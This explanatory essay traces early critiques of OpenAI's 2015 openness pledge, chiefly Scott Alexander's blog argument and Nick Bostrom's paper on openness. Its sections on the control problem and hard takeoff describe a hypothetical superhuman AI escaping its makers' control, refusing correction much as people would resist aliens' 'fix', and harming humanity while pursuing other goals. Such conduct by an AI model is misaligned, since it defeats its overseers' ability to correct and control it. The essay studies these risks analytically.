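# Early critiques of OpenAI's commitment to openness, 2015 to 2017

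## What did OpenAI say about openness when it launched?

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory for research on artificial intelligence (AI). Its leaders promised to encourage their researchers to publish, share any patents, and make what they built available to everyone. They presented this openness partly as a safety measure, reasoning that powerful AI is less dangerous in many hands than in a few. Some outside observers believed the opposite. Within a week, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex, that open release would give powerful AI to whoever was least careful with it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a longer and more guarded analysis of the same question in 2016.

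### The laboratory and its rivals

OpenAI's co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to become research director. Seven other engineers and scientists completed the founding team. The founders announced the laboratory on Friday 11 December 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) noted that the news coincided with the field's biggest technical conference, in Montreal. Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud-computing arm and a few others together committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few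 years.

Google and DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, led the field at the time. Both worked on deep learning, in which programmers design a general structure that adjusts itself to examples, instead of writing rules for each task. The method had produced striking results in recognising images and speech, but it was still far from anything frightening. MIT Technology Review wrote that reaching even a toddler's level of intelligence would take much more.

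A few days after the launch, Andrej Karpathy, one of the seven founders, explained their reasoning to the journalist Shelly Fan in *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015). He said that very few laboratories and large companies were hiring many of the people who did groundbreaking work. If AI one day became dangerous, or people used it dangerously, it was not clear to him that anyone would want a big for-profit company to have a huge lead, let alone a monopoly. He said a non-profit would at least have different incentives.

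### The wording of the announcement

Brockman and Sutskever signed the launch announcement. Critics most often quoted a line near the top. In the version on its website today, OpenAI (2015) writes that it believes AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

As the founders first published it, the line ended "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the full text with that ending on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, written minutes after the post went up, has the same ending, as does MIT Technology Review's report of the next day. The word "safely" seems to have been dropped early, since the Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit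 $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), also dated 11 December, has the shorter version. Alexander's critique, the best-known one of the promise, also quoted the shorter version, which lacks the sentence's only safety qualification.

The founders encouraged publication but did not commit to it. They said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". OpenAI would share any patents "with the world" and collaborate freely with other institutions, and it expected to work with companies. Fortune (2015) summarized this as a promise that any advances would be publicly available, which is a stronger claim than the founders made.

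The certificate of incorporation that the founders filed in Delaware three days before the launch is more cautious. Few people can have read it at the time, but the founders later attached it to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. It commits the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open source a program is to release its code so that anyone may use and change it. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" give the corporation considerable room not to release its code.

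### The interview with Steven Levy

Musk and Altman spoke much more freely when the technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed them for the online magazine Backchannel. Most of the remarks that alarmed critics come from this interview, and Alexander quoted a long passage from it before replying.

Musk told Levy that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number. "We think probably many is good," he said. He also thought it was good to tie AI as closely as possible to the will of individual people. Altman agreed, and wanted AI to empower individuals and be freely available to them, as opposed to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

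Levy then asked whether OpenAI's own work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" rather than, say, only by Google. He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." People who repurposed the work would not have to share what they made, so a secretive group could have built on OpenAI's results and given nothing back.

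Altman's promise was the broadest made at the launch. It covered everything OpenAI might develop, explicitly including a system more intelligent than people, and had none of the qualifications in the certificate or the first version of the announcement. Critics had good reason to take it at face value because it was a public statement by a co-chair, though he made it to a journalist, and people speak more loosely in conversation than in a legal filing.

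Levy asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk called it an excellent question and said that the founders had debated it quite a bit. Altman argued that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to "work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

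In an answer that The Kurzweil Library printed beside Altman's, Musk said the best defence against the misuse of AI is to "empower as many people as possible" with it. If everyone has AI powers, he reasoned, no single person or small group can have an AI superpower. Gizmodo compared this reasoning to the claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Whether many AIs would restrain a dangerous one became one of the main points of dispute between OpenAI's defenders and its critics.

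Levy asked about misuse, meaning harm that people do deliberately with an AI they control. Altman's reply conflated misuse with loss of control, in which an AI "goes off the rails" and may cause harm that nobody intended. The critics cared far more about loss of control than about misuse.

### Three meanings of "open"

OpenAI's launch statements differ in what they promise. A laboratory can be open in at least three ways: it can publish its research, release its code, or share the benefits of the AI it builds. It can do any one of these without the other two.

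Publishing research means sharing methods and findings, usually in papers. The sentence about encouraging researchers to publish directly supports this meaning of openness, which was the least unusual of the three. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* points out that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences and regularly posted it online. Karpathy granted that the companies had a good recent record, but said that secrecy still surrounded much of their work and that they had no very strong incentive to share it.

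Releasing code goes further, because others don't have to rebuild a system from its description. The announcement mentions code alongside papers and blog posts, the certificate refers to open-sourcing technology, and Altman told Levy that even a superhuman system would be open source. Code releases also vary in how much they share. Google had recently released TensorFlow, a software toolkit for building systems that learn from data, and Fan asked Karpathy how OpenAI would be any different. He replied that such toolkits were "tiny specks" of a company's research. They help others do research, whereas Altman was promising the results themselves, which others could build on.

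Sharing a patent removes a legal obstacle for people who want to use the invention. It doesn't reveal anything new, because patents are already public documents.

OpenAI could share the benefits of AI without disclosing how it works. Patients can benefit from a drug without knowing how the manufacturer makes it, and people could likewise benefit from an AI whose design stayed secret. The announcement has plenty of language about shared benefits that doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing code. OpenAI wrote that its goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and that as a non-profit it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders".

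The sentence about broad and even distribution is harder to interpret. Its subject is AI itself, so the natural reading is that people would get the technology and not merely benefit from it. That fits Altman's talk of open source, though a company could also let people use a system while keeping its code private. The wording had changed six months later, in June, when OpenAI (2016) set out its technical goals and described its mission as ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

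Even in December 2015 the founders did not agree on how far the promise went, and Karpathy described limits that are difficult to reconcile with Altman's "anything". Fan asked him a version of Levy's question, whether a fully open approach would increase the risk of abuse if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence. Karpathy compared this to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, whose dangers scientists had just met in Washington to discuss. If something like that happened at OpenAI, he said, "we'd have to talk about it", and he added, "We are not obligated to share everything". In that sense, he said, the company's name was a misnomer, although it would share by default.

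Bostrom, who wanted to analyse openness in general, distinguished more than three kinds. A developer might be open about its data, its safety techniques, its capabilities or its goals, and each kind could have different consequences. Unless he specified otherwise, he used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms, insights and ideas. This covers the first two meanings but not the third, sharing the benefits. Most of the critics who objected to open AI also had this definition in mind, and hardly anyone objected to sharing the benefits.

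### Superintelligence, takeoff and the control problem

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Elektor's *OpenAI*, which covered the launch, quoted a definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field. Bostrom argued that such a machine might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, if people did not manage its development carefully. The book is dense but became a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported a few weeks before OpenAI's launch.

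In a blog post earlier in 2015, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, OpenAI co-founder Altman called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject and described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander's popular introduction to Bostrom's ideas, Altman's co-founder Musk had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and given $10 million to study the danger. The two sides of the dispute over openness therefore mostly shared a fear of advanced AI but drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

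Part of the disagreement was about how fast AI would advance. In a hard takeoff, AI jumps from modest ability to superintelligence within days or months. Alexander gives the example of a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In a slow takeoff, progress is gradual, so people have time to test each system, adapt to it and respond when something goes wrong.

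OpenAI's founders had not decided whether AI would advance suddenly or gradually. Altman wrote in his post that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or it might be so gradual that people barely noticed. Karpathy told Fan that an AI at the level of a chimpanzee would scare him as much as one at the level of a human, since evolution had gone from one to the other very quickly. The history of his field reassured him, because he saw fast and accelerating progress in it but no sudden breakthroughs.

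The critics also relied on the control problem, the problem of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend. It would arise even without a Dr. Evil, and Altman's post briefly explains why. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure of success for it to maximise, and programs often do so in ways that nobody predicted. A very capable system might therefore wipe people out while pursuing a quite different goal, for instance because it could use the resources they live on. Altman compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without ill will towards the bacteria.

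Bostrom discussed two broad kinds of remedy. One is to limit what an AI can do, for example by denying it internet access, and the other is to give it human values, so that it acts for people's benefit of its own accord. OpenAI had not begun work on either. Karpathy told Fan that the laboratory was "not currently actively working on AI safety", and that much of the research it had in mind looked conventional.

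## Why did Scott Alexander argue that AI should not be open?

Scott Alexander, who writes under a pen name, had run the blog Slate Star Codex since 2013. He posted *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, and it drew nearly 800 comments. Alexander was not an AI researcher. He took his view of advanced AI mostly from Bostrom, and referred readers to *Superintelligence* for the full case. His own contribution was to apply that view to OpenAI, arguing that if Bostrom's worries were sound, a laboratory that cared about safety should not give its work away.

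Alexander revised the wording at some point after posting. Quotations here are from the current blog version unless attributed to the older one.

### The home-made bomb

Alexander opens with a parable in which some rich and clever people take seriously the atomic bombs that H. G. Wells imagined in a 1914 novel. They worry that the first country to get the bomb will rule the world, so in 1920 they start their own Manhattan Project. They learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one nation to corner. This makes them more worried about a monopoly, so they keep working until they find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the engine parts of a Model T Ford. Unless the builder gets it exactly right, though, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The group declares victory because nobody can now monopolise the bomb. They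 post instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

The elites stand for OpenAI's founders, and the monopoly they fear is a single company or government with the only powerful AI. Nobody in the story means any harm. The danger comes from households failing to build the bomb properly, and Alexander is mainly concerned about similar accidents with AI.

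Posting the plans to everyone is much worse than running one careful project because each additional team adds another chance of disaster. Alexander doesn't give the arithmetic, but suppose a competent team has a 1% chance of botching the device. If one team tries, the world very probably survives. If a hundred such teams try independently, the chance that at least one botches it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Publication would also bring in teams that are much more likely to fail.

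Alexander chose the parable's assumptions to favor his conclusion. Almost anyone can make the new bomb, a badly made one usually explodes while being built, and a single accident destroys a hemisphere. In the rest of the essay, he has to show that AI might be similar.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Levy had asked Musk and Altman about Dr. Evil, but Alexander thought a human villain was the wrong thing to worry about. He complained that everyone in the interview talked about who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave or something". If Dr. Evil ever managed to use one, he argued, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean that somebody could control it.

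Alexander is making a point about likelihood here. He thinks control is so difficult that the first people to build a superintelligence probably won't have it, whatever their intentions, and that misuse becomes the main problem only once somebody has solved control. His words are hard to defend if taken literally, because a malicious person with an obedient superintelligence could do almost anything, including things many people would consider worse than extinction.

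Alexander replaces Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test a system until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral isn't wicked, but doesn't worry about these risks and wants to finish first. If Dr. Good wins the race, people get an AI that protects human values, but if Dr. Amoral wins, they get one that has no concern for them and probably kills them.

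Dr. Amoral has the advantage because he saves years by skipping testing. "He will win any fair fight," Alexander writes. The hope had always been that the fight would be unfair, because the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good. Their talent would give Dr. Good a lead, and therefore time to test.

Publishing research removes a careful team's lead over careless ones. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out the basic principles of AI and posts them online, but holds off from building a superintelligence until the safety work is done. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and runs them. While the principles were secret, a careless team could go no faster than its own discoveries allowed, but once they are public, anyone can run the best existing design, and the timing depends only on who is willing to do it soonest. Alexander therefore says openness lets "the most careless person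 in the world" set the speed of AI research. Bostrom analysed races of this kind much more carefully the following year.

The model makes several assumptions about Dr. Good's published work, some safer than others. One is that the work is nearly complete. If Dr. Good has released only some image-recognition code, Dr. Amoral still has most of the work to do. Alexander had a fair reason to make this assumption, because Altman's promise to Levy had covered even a superhuman AI. The argument would be much weaker against a laboratory that published freely for years and then stopped.

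Alexander also assumes that running the plans is easy. Dr. Amoral "sticks them in his supercomputer", and it doesn't seem to matter how many people own one. Bill Hibbard, who had petitioned for AI research to be transparent, answered the essay three months later in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources, which would play the role of uranium in Alexander's parable. Alexander later came to think he had been wrong about this. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he recalled that he and other objectors had "assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak", since they did not yet know how much would depend on computing power, training and scale.

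This correction reduces the danger but does not remove it. If only a handful of organisations can afford the hardware, publication no longer enables every careless person to build a dangerous AI, but it can still enable a careless, wealthy company to do so. In December 2015, Alexander suspected such companies of racing to develop AI.

### From a cow to a superintelligence

Alexander expected that if AI advanced slowly, there would be many AIs of roughly equal ability, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. The remaining question would be who controlled them, and he wrote that OpenAI's approach "makes the most sense" for this problem. In a hard takeoff, he argued, giving everybody an AI would achieve nothing, because there would be too little time between the first useful AI and one beyond anyone's control.

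Alexander gives two main reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. The first is that something like it has already happened. By his figures, evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but it took only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagines scoring animal intelligence by how much evolutionary work each level required. Nematode worms might score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. On this scale, only a tenth of a point separates a species that lions often ate from one that needs laws to keep it from wiping out lions.

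His other reason is that intelligence seems easy to increase once the basics are in place. Breeders could raise human intelligence by selecting for it, without inventing any new part of the brain. He suggests that biological trade-offs, such as how large a head can pass through the birth canal, are mostly what limit people. Computers don't face such constraints, so researchers might need to do the hard design work only up to the level of a cow. They could then reach human intelligence by setting the number of simulated neurons to a hundred billion, and superintelligence by raising it to a trillion.

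The scores on the animal scale are invented, and Alexander doesn't claim otherwise. A bigger problem is that his two stretches of history show different kinds of change. People who made spears a few tens of thousands of years ago had much the same brains as people who made atomic bombs, but lacked the knowledge that hundreds of later generations would build up. So the second, much faster stretch is evidence of how quickly a species can accumulate knowledge, but only weak evidence of how quickly a mind can become more intelligent.

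A commenter called Gbdub disputed Alexander's argument about neurons. Alexander had written in another comment that the step from rat to human differed in kind from the step from flatworm to rat, and Gbdub asked how that fit with a takeoff that needed only more of the same. Gbdub argued that if size determined intelligence, blue whales would have a space programme and a small dog would not be cleverer than a cow. Adding neurons to a cow's brain might produce only "a really smart cow". Gbdub allowed that scaling up might take an AI from slightly below human level to the level of an unusually clever human, but saw no reason to think that the next step, to something godlike, would be equally easy.

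I think Gbdub is right about the extra zero, and Alexander's reply about rats makes his own position more awkward.

 

Despite this objection, a hard takeoff remains possible. Whatever separates people from cows evolved fairly quickly and without many new parts, so engineers might develop it quickly too. But the biology doesn't show how quickly, and it gives no reason to expect a month in particular.

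### Why testing might not be enough

Even a sudden takeoff would be harmless if the resulting AI did what people wanted. Alexander thinks this is unlikely by default, because computers follow their instructions literally rather than doing what the programmers meant. His example is Google Maps, which still occasionally directs someone over a cliff or across an ocean, even though finding a route is a fairly simple task, excellent engineers have refined the software for years, and tens of millions of people use it every day.

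When that happens, Google patches the program, but a system more powerful than its makers might not accept a patch. Alexander asks readers to imagine that aliens arrive, explain that they created humanity, and say that people were meant to have an urge to eat their children but lack it because of a mistake. People would understand what the aliens had intended and would still fight them to avoid being corrected. In the same way, a clever AI might work out that its designers never intended its goals, yet have no reason to change them.

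A commenter, Michael Watts, asked why a superintelligence would be worse than a human at understanding what people mean. Alexander's argument doesn't require that it would be. He argues that designers have to give the AI its goals while it is still too simple to understand what they mean, and that by the time it does understand, it may not care. Whether designers have to work in that order is open to dispute, but greater intelligence alone wouldn't make the AI care about what they meant.

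Dr. Good's remedy is careful testing. A commenter called Daniel thought testing was a reason to favour openness, because if AI as smart as a rat turned out to be full of unexpected faults, OpenAI could publish the fact and warn everyone in time. Alexander replied that evolution had given animals an urge to have sex, which led flatworms, rats, cows and monkeys to reproduce, but stopped working reliably once humans became intelligent enough to invent contraceptives. Testing on rats would not have revealed this flaw, because rats can't invent contraceptives.

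The analogy shows that some faults could stay hidden until an AI reaches human level. It doesn't show that all of them would, and Daniel's proposal would still catch the others. The analogy is also a problem for Dr. Good's plan to spend years testing cow-level systems. If those tests miss the faults that matter most, secrecy only gives Dr. Good more time for work that may not succeed. Alexander could reply that a poor chance of success is better than none, since he thinks people would have no chance if Dr. Amoral ran the program first.

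### Was a monopoly so bad?

Alexander then asks what OpenAI's founders feared so much that they would run this risk to prevent it. He can't tell from their statements whether they expected AI to develop quickly or slowly, or whether they feared one company, several companies or the rich in general, so he considers each possibility.

Alexander considers the risk that one company might come to dominate software that everybody needs. He says Microsoft had done that with Windows, and people were terrified of what it would do next, but Apple and Google overtook it. AI might also make the rich richer, but he argues that software costs almost nothing to copy and that companies already compete to give away very complex programs. Rich people might get premium versions, but he can't weigh that "on the same scale" as the probable destruction of humanity. If a company grew too powerful, he says, the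 government could regulate it or break it up.

Alexander argues that someone with an AI could become stronger than the government only in a hard takeoff, where the AI grew strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone could respond. If the AI also stayed obedient, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", and publishing the research would make it available to him. This is the only scenario in which Alexander takes misuse seriously, and he counts it against openness as well.

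The remaining scenario is that a corporation secretly builds an AI more powerful than the government. Alexander says he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google co-founder Larry Page, but he finds it hard to worry much about Page ruling. He adds that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly did not press its advantage.

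This is the weakest part of the essay. Alexander assumes that the government would notice and act against concentrations of power, and he doesn't ask what would happen if the government itself had the monopoly. He also doesn't consider how long a monopoly might last. Microsoft's rivals could overtake it because they could hire equally clever people, but the owner of an obedient superintelligence might prevent any rival from ever appearing. The founders could reasonably have regarded a permanent dictatorship as nearly as catastrophic as extinction. Alexander asked them for "a much stronger case" that the risk was so terrible, and he was right that they had not published one, but his jokes about Larry Page don't show that nobody could make it.

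### An act of desperation

Musk, Altman and Thiel knew all this, which puzzled Alexander. They had read Bostrom and worried about the same dangers. He hoped that they either knew something he didn't or had made a simple mistake and would correct it.

Alexander feared a third explanation, that OpenAI might be "an act of desperation". People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, with "various Dr. Amorals" moving so fast that no Dr. Good could keep pace and stay careful. OpenAI would then be a gamble by a Dr. Good who had fallen behind and hoped that academics and open-source programmers would help. Alexander said he wouldn't second-guess such a decision. He only hoped that the founders would not skimp on safety research and that they had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

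The evidence for this guess is thin, since Alexander names none of the people he talked to and doesn't report what they said. The guess is also in tension with his main argument, because Dr. Good can only give away a lead by publishing if Dr. Good has one. If the careless teams were already ahead, OpenAI's openness would do less harm than Alexander had claimed, and might even be worth trying.

In reply to a reader's comment, Alexander wrote that he would have been "pretty happy with OpenAI as long as it wasn't open", meaning a Dr. Good who worked in secret, built as large a lead as possible and used nothing until it was safe. So he did not object to a new laboratory or to concentrating power in the hands of careful people, though he did not explain how outsiders could tell who was careful. He agreed with another reader that superhuman AI was probably at least 40 years away, but still thought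 OpenAI had changed the field.

Alexander had seen OpenAI in 2015 as a response to an AI race, but by 2023 he saw it as a cause of one. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, which discusses a statement from the company, he wrote that people worried about AI had wanted above all to avoid a race by letting DeepMind proceed slowly, and that Musk had "murdered that plan" when he founded OpenAI.

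### The argument laid out

Alexander never sets out his reasoning as a list. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. AI may jump from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time.
2. A superhuman AI will probably escape control unless its makers do long and careful safety work before the jump.
3. Some developers will skip that work, and skipping it makes them faster.
4. If careful developers publish what they know, careless ones can use it before the safety work is finished.
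5. So, if AI does jump suddenly and is hard to control, openness makes human extinction more likely.
6. If AI instead develops slowly and is easy to control, openness helps to prevent a monopoly, but a monopoly would be far less bad than extinction.
7. Therefore developers should not make powerful AI open, unless the dangerous world is extremely improbable.

Alexander's argument depends mostly on the claims that publication helps careless developers more than careful ones and that monopoly is a minor evil compared with extinction. Hardly anyone would deny his premise that some developers will cut corners. He spends more of the essay on the hard takeoff and the control problem, but his argument only needs them to be reasonably likely.

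He gives no numbers. The following calculation is a reconstruction of the argument's structure, with figures chosen purely for illustration. Let *p* be the probability of the dangerous world, in which takeoff is fast and control is hard. Let *a* be the amount by which openness raises the risk of extinction in that world, and *b* the amount by which it lowers the risk of monopoly in the safe one. Finally, let *R* be how many times worse extinction is than monopoly. Openness then does more harm than good when

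*p* × *a* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose the dangerous world has a probability of 0.1, and openness increases the risk of extinction there by 0.2 but reduces the risk of monopoly in the safe world by 0.3. The left side is then 0.02 × *R* and the right side is 0.27, so openness is the worse choice if extinction is more than 13.5 times as bad as monopoly. Changing even one of these figures moves that threshold a lot.

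| What changes | New figure | Openness loses if extinction is worse than monopoly by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 13.5 times |
| The dangerous world is as likely as not | *p* = 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| The dangerous world is a remote possibility | *p* = 0.01 | 148.5 times |
| Careless developers would get the knowledge anyway | *a* = 0.02 | 135 times |
| Governments would break up most monopolies anyway | *b* = 0.03 | 1.35 times |

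Alexander clearly thinks extinction is much more than 13.5 times as bad. If he put it at a thousand times, openness would be the worse choice whenever the probability of the dangerous world was above about 0.15%. At that ratio, someone could think he was almost certainly wrong about takeoff and still have to accept his conclusion. A person who expects a monopoly to become a permanent tyranny might put the ratio at 2 or 3, and should then favour openness on the original figures.

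The most important disagreement, though, is about whether *a* is positive, meaning whether openness raises the risk of extinction in the dangerous world. Altman expected many AIs to restrain a dangerous one. If he was right, openness would lower that risk, and no ratio, however large, would count against openness. Alexander answers that in a hard takeoff, the first AI would be out of reach before the others could restrain it.

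The calculation leaves out two mixed cases. If takeoff is fast but AI stays obedient, openness arms Dr. Evil, as Alexander points out, which would strengthen his case. If progress is slow but control is hard, people would have time to find and correct faults, and having more outsiders look at the code might help. Alexander says very little about this second case. That is a serious gap, because it is the case in which someone could share his fear of losing control and still want AI research to be open.

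### The two versions of the essay

The Future of Life Institute republished the essay under the same date, 17 December 2015, and its copy differs from the text now on Slate Star Codex in dozens of places. Many of the changes only tighten the prose. These affect the tone or the argument:

| Subject | Copy dated 17 December 2015 | Text now on the blog |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this is the dangerous world | "I think we live in a different world", where AI advances fast and is hard to control | Alexander only asks "what if we don't live in a world" of slow progress and easy control |
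| Whether powerful AI would be usable | "Most of the people thinking about AI risk" doubt it | Alexander asks the question without appealing to anyone |
| OpenAI's strategy in a hard takeoff | "looks a lot more problematic" | "stops being useful" |
| What an AI achieves within a month in a hard takeoff | It has "solved P = NP" | It has "proved the Riemann hypothesis" |
| Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons | "more dangerous than nukes" | "potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
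| Alexander's feeling about the race | "terrified" | "scared" |

Changing the mathematical problem does not affect the argument. P = NP is the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and the Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The new example is perhaps a little neater, since most experts believe P = NP is false.

The first change matters more. In the older copy, Alexander asserts that people live in the dangerous world, while in the current text he only asks whether they might. This barely weakens his argument, which works even if the dangerous world is fairly unlikely. But he made his verdict on OpenAI's strategy in a hard takeoff harsher.

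The older wording first appeared on the blog and was not the institute's edit. Two early commenters on Slate Star Codex quote phrases that are no longer in the post. One of them, signing as mister k, objected to the repeated appeals to what most people thinking about AI risk believe, and compared them to citing Bible scholars on the divinity of Christ. The post no longer includes those words, possibly because Alexander accepted the criticism, though he doesn't say so.

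He probably made the changes after Christmas, though how long after is unknown. On 26 December another blog reposted the first two parts in the older wording, although its owner could have copied them some days earlier. People who read the essay in its first days therefore read the more confident version, in which Alexander said outright that AI would advance quickly and dangerously.

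## What did Nick Bostrom conclude about openness?

Alexander took most of his fears about AI from Bostrom, but Bostrom's view of openness was milder. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged that publishing research and code does good in the near term but probably becomes dangerous once superintelligence is close. He thought openness about safety techniques and a laboratory's goals was desirable at every stage. He did not say whether founding OpenAI had been a mistake.

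### Two versions of one paper

Bostrom wrote the paper as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied humanity's long-term future. He finished it in April 2016, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*, and the institute issued it as a technical report. The journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper that November after peer review, put it online in February 2017 and printed it in its May issue.

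The two versions have the same argument and conclusions, almost word for word. For the journal, Bostrom turned the footnotes into endnotes, added one on why people write free software, and thanked another colleague, Miles Brundage, who was building a game-theoretic model of openness. The only sizeable addition is a box of four policy implications, which is blunter than the rest of the paper. In it, Bostrom calls the danger of a race "a central concern" and recommends "partial openness" that lets outsiders help with safety and supervise a project's plans. He had already made both points in the 2016 report, so critics can cite either version for the same argument.

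In both versions, Bostrom thanked DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments and discussion. Researchers from DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute also met every week to discuss technical safety. DeepMind was OpenAI's most obvious rival, and it stood to gain if people came to believe that a careful leader should keep its lead. However, Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on who the leader is, and he thanked more than a dozen other people.

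### Openness by degrees

Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question and called his own analysis preliminary. He asked whether somewhat more openness than laboratories already practised would make the world better or worse (the effect "on the margin"), and did not compare complete openness with complete secrecy.

Bostrom's shorthand definition of openness requires a developer to release code promptly and publish ideas freely, and to do both continuously. A laboratory that worked in private for two years and then published everything would not meet it.

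A laboratory that met this definition could still be more open. It could install always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings, or hire out its employees as consultants to other groups working on similar problems. Bostrom didn't recommend either, but used them to show that openness is "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. A laboratory might release its code but keep its data private, or share both while hiding its plans. The question in Alexander's title, whether AI should be open, therefore has no single answer.

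### Faster spread, weaker incentives

In the short term, openness lets more people use existing AI techniques sooner, because copying an algorithm costs almost nothing and one person's use of it doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, because so much AI research was already public.

Over a period long enough for new research to reach the market, openness also affects how much research companies pay for. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have pointed to a trade-off. A company that can keep an idea to itself charges more for it, which is bad for customers today, but the hope of such profits is part of why companies look for ideas. A law or strong professional norm that forced every developer to be open could therefore slow AI development.

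Bostrom noted that some incentives to do original research would survive openness. Companies do such research partly to keep their staff able to understand work done elsewhere. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even without a patent. A company can also profit if its idea makes something it owns more valuable. For example, a mining company benefits from a new technique that lets it extract ore it already owns, even if competitors copy the technique. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so laboratories that want to hire the best young researchers have a self-interested reason to let them.

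Openness would also free developers from having to negotiate over overlapping patents, and researchers at different companies would waste less time solving the same problem separately. Bostrom concluded that nobody could say in general whether a rule in favour of openness would speed up progress or slow it down.

He added that slightly slower progress might still leave people better off, because more of them could use each advance, but much slower progress would not. As a hypothetical example, if openness doubled the benefit people get from AI at any given level of technology but reduced the technology's annual improvement from 10% to 9%, people would be better off under openness for about 76 years. If annual improvement fell to 5% instead, they would be better off for only about 15 years.

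The case for openness is stronger when only one laboratory chooses to be more open than its commercial interest would dictate. Other companies can still keep secrets and earn profits, so most of the worry about incentives disappears while the benefits remain. But Bostrom cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, a philanthropist who gives inventions away drives out so much commercial research that growth falls. On balance, Bostrom still thought a philanthropic funder would probably speed progress more by being open, at least if it worked on theory or general methods and not on a product that competed with commercial ones.

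That description fits OpenAI in 2015 well. It was a non-profit living on donations, it planned general research, and it had nothing to sell.

Bostrom thought faster AI progress would be good in the near and medium term. AI-enabled vehicles, for example, might eventually prevent most of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths that occurred each year. He took the dangers seriously, including autonomous weapons, cyber attacks, surveillance of dissidents and accidents in complex automated systems. But he thought good effects in each of these areas might be at least as likely, such as weapons that killed fewer bystanders. A laboratory also could not easily publish only the harmless parts of its research, because basic research on learning is useful for nearly everything.

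Bostrom treated job losses and inequality from AI like those from any other kind of automation, which has made people much richer over time despite painful transitions. This is the weakest part of his case for the near term, since it assumes that AI will affect work much as earlier machines did. He acknowledged that he based his optimism about the medium term largely on extrapolating from the past.

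### What dominates in the long term

Bostrom thought that once AI approaches or exceeds human ability, two problems matter more than the considerations above, and he called both "paramount". One is the control problem. The other, which he called the political problem, is how to ensure that the people or institutions empowered by advanced AI use it for the common good. Alexander had written almost entirely about control and treated the political problem as minor.

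Openness could affect these problems by speeding up AI development, narrowing the gaps between competing developers, or bringing more outsiders into the work.

Faster AI development would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expected safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so research on making AI more capable would gain more from openness across the field than research on making it safe. Safety work might also be harder to divide among scattered volunteers. And he believed that AI safety was probably growing faster than the rest of AI, in which case a delay would let it catch up.

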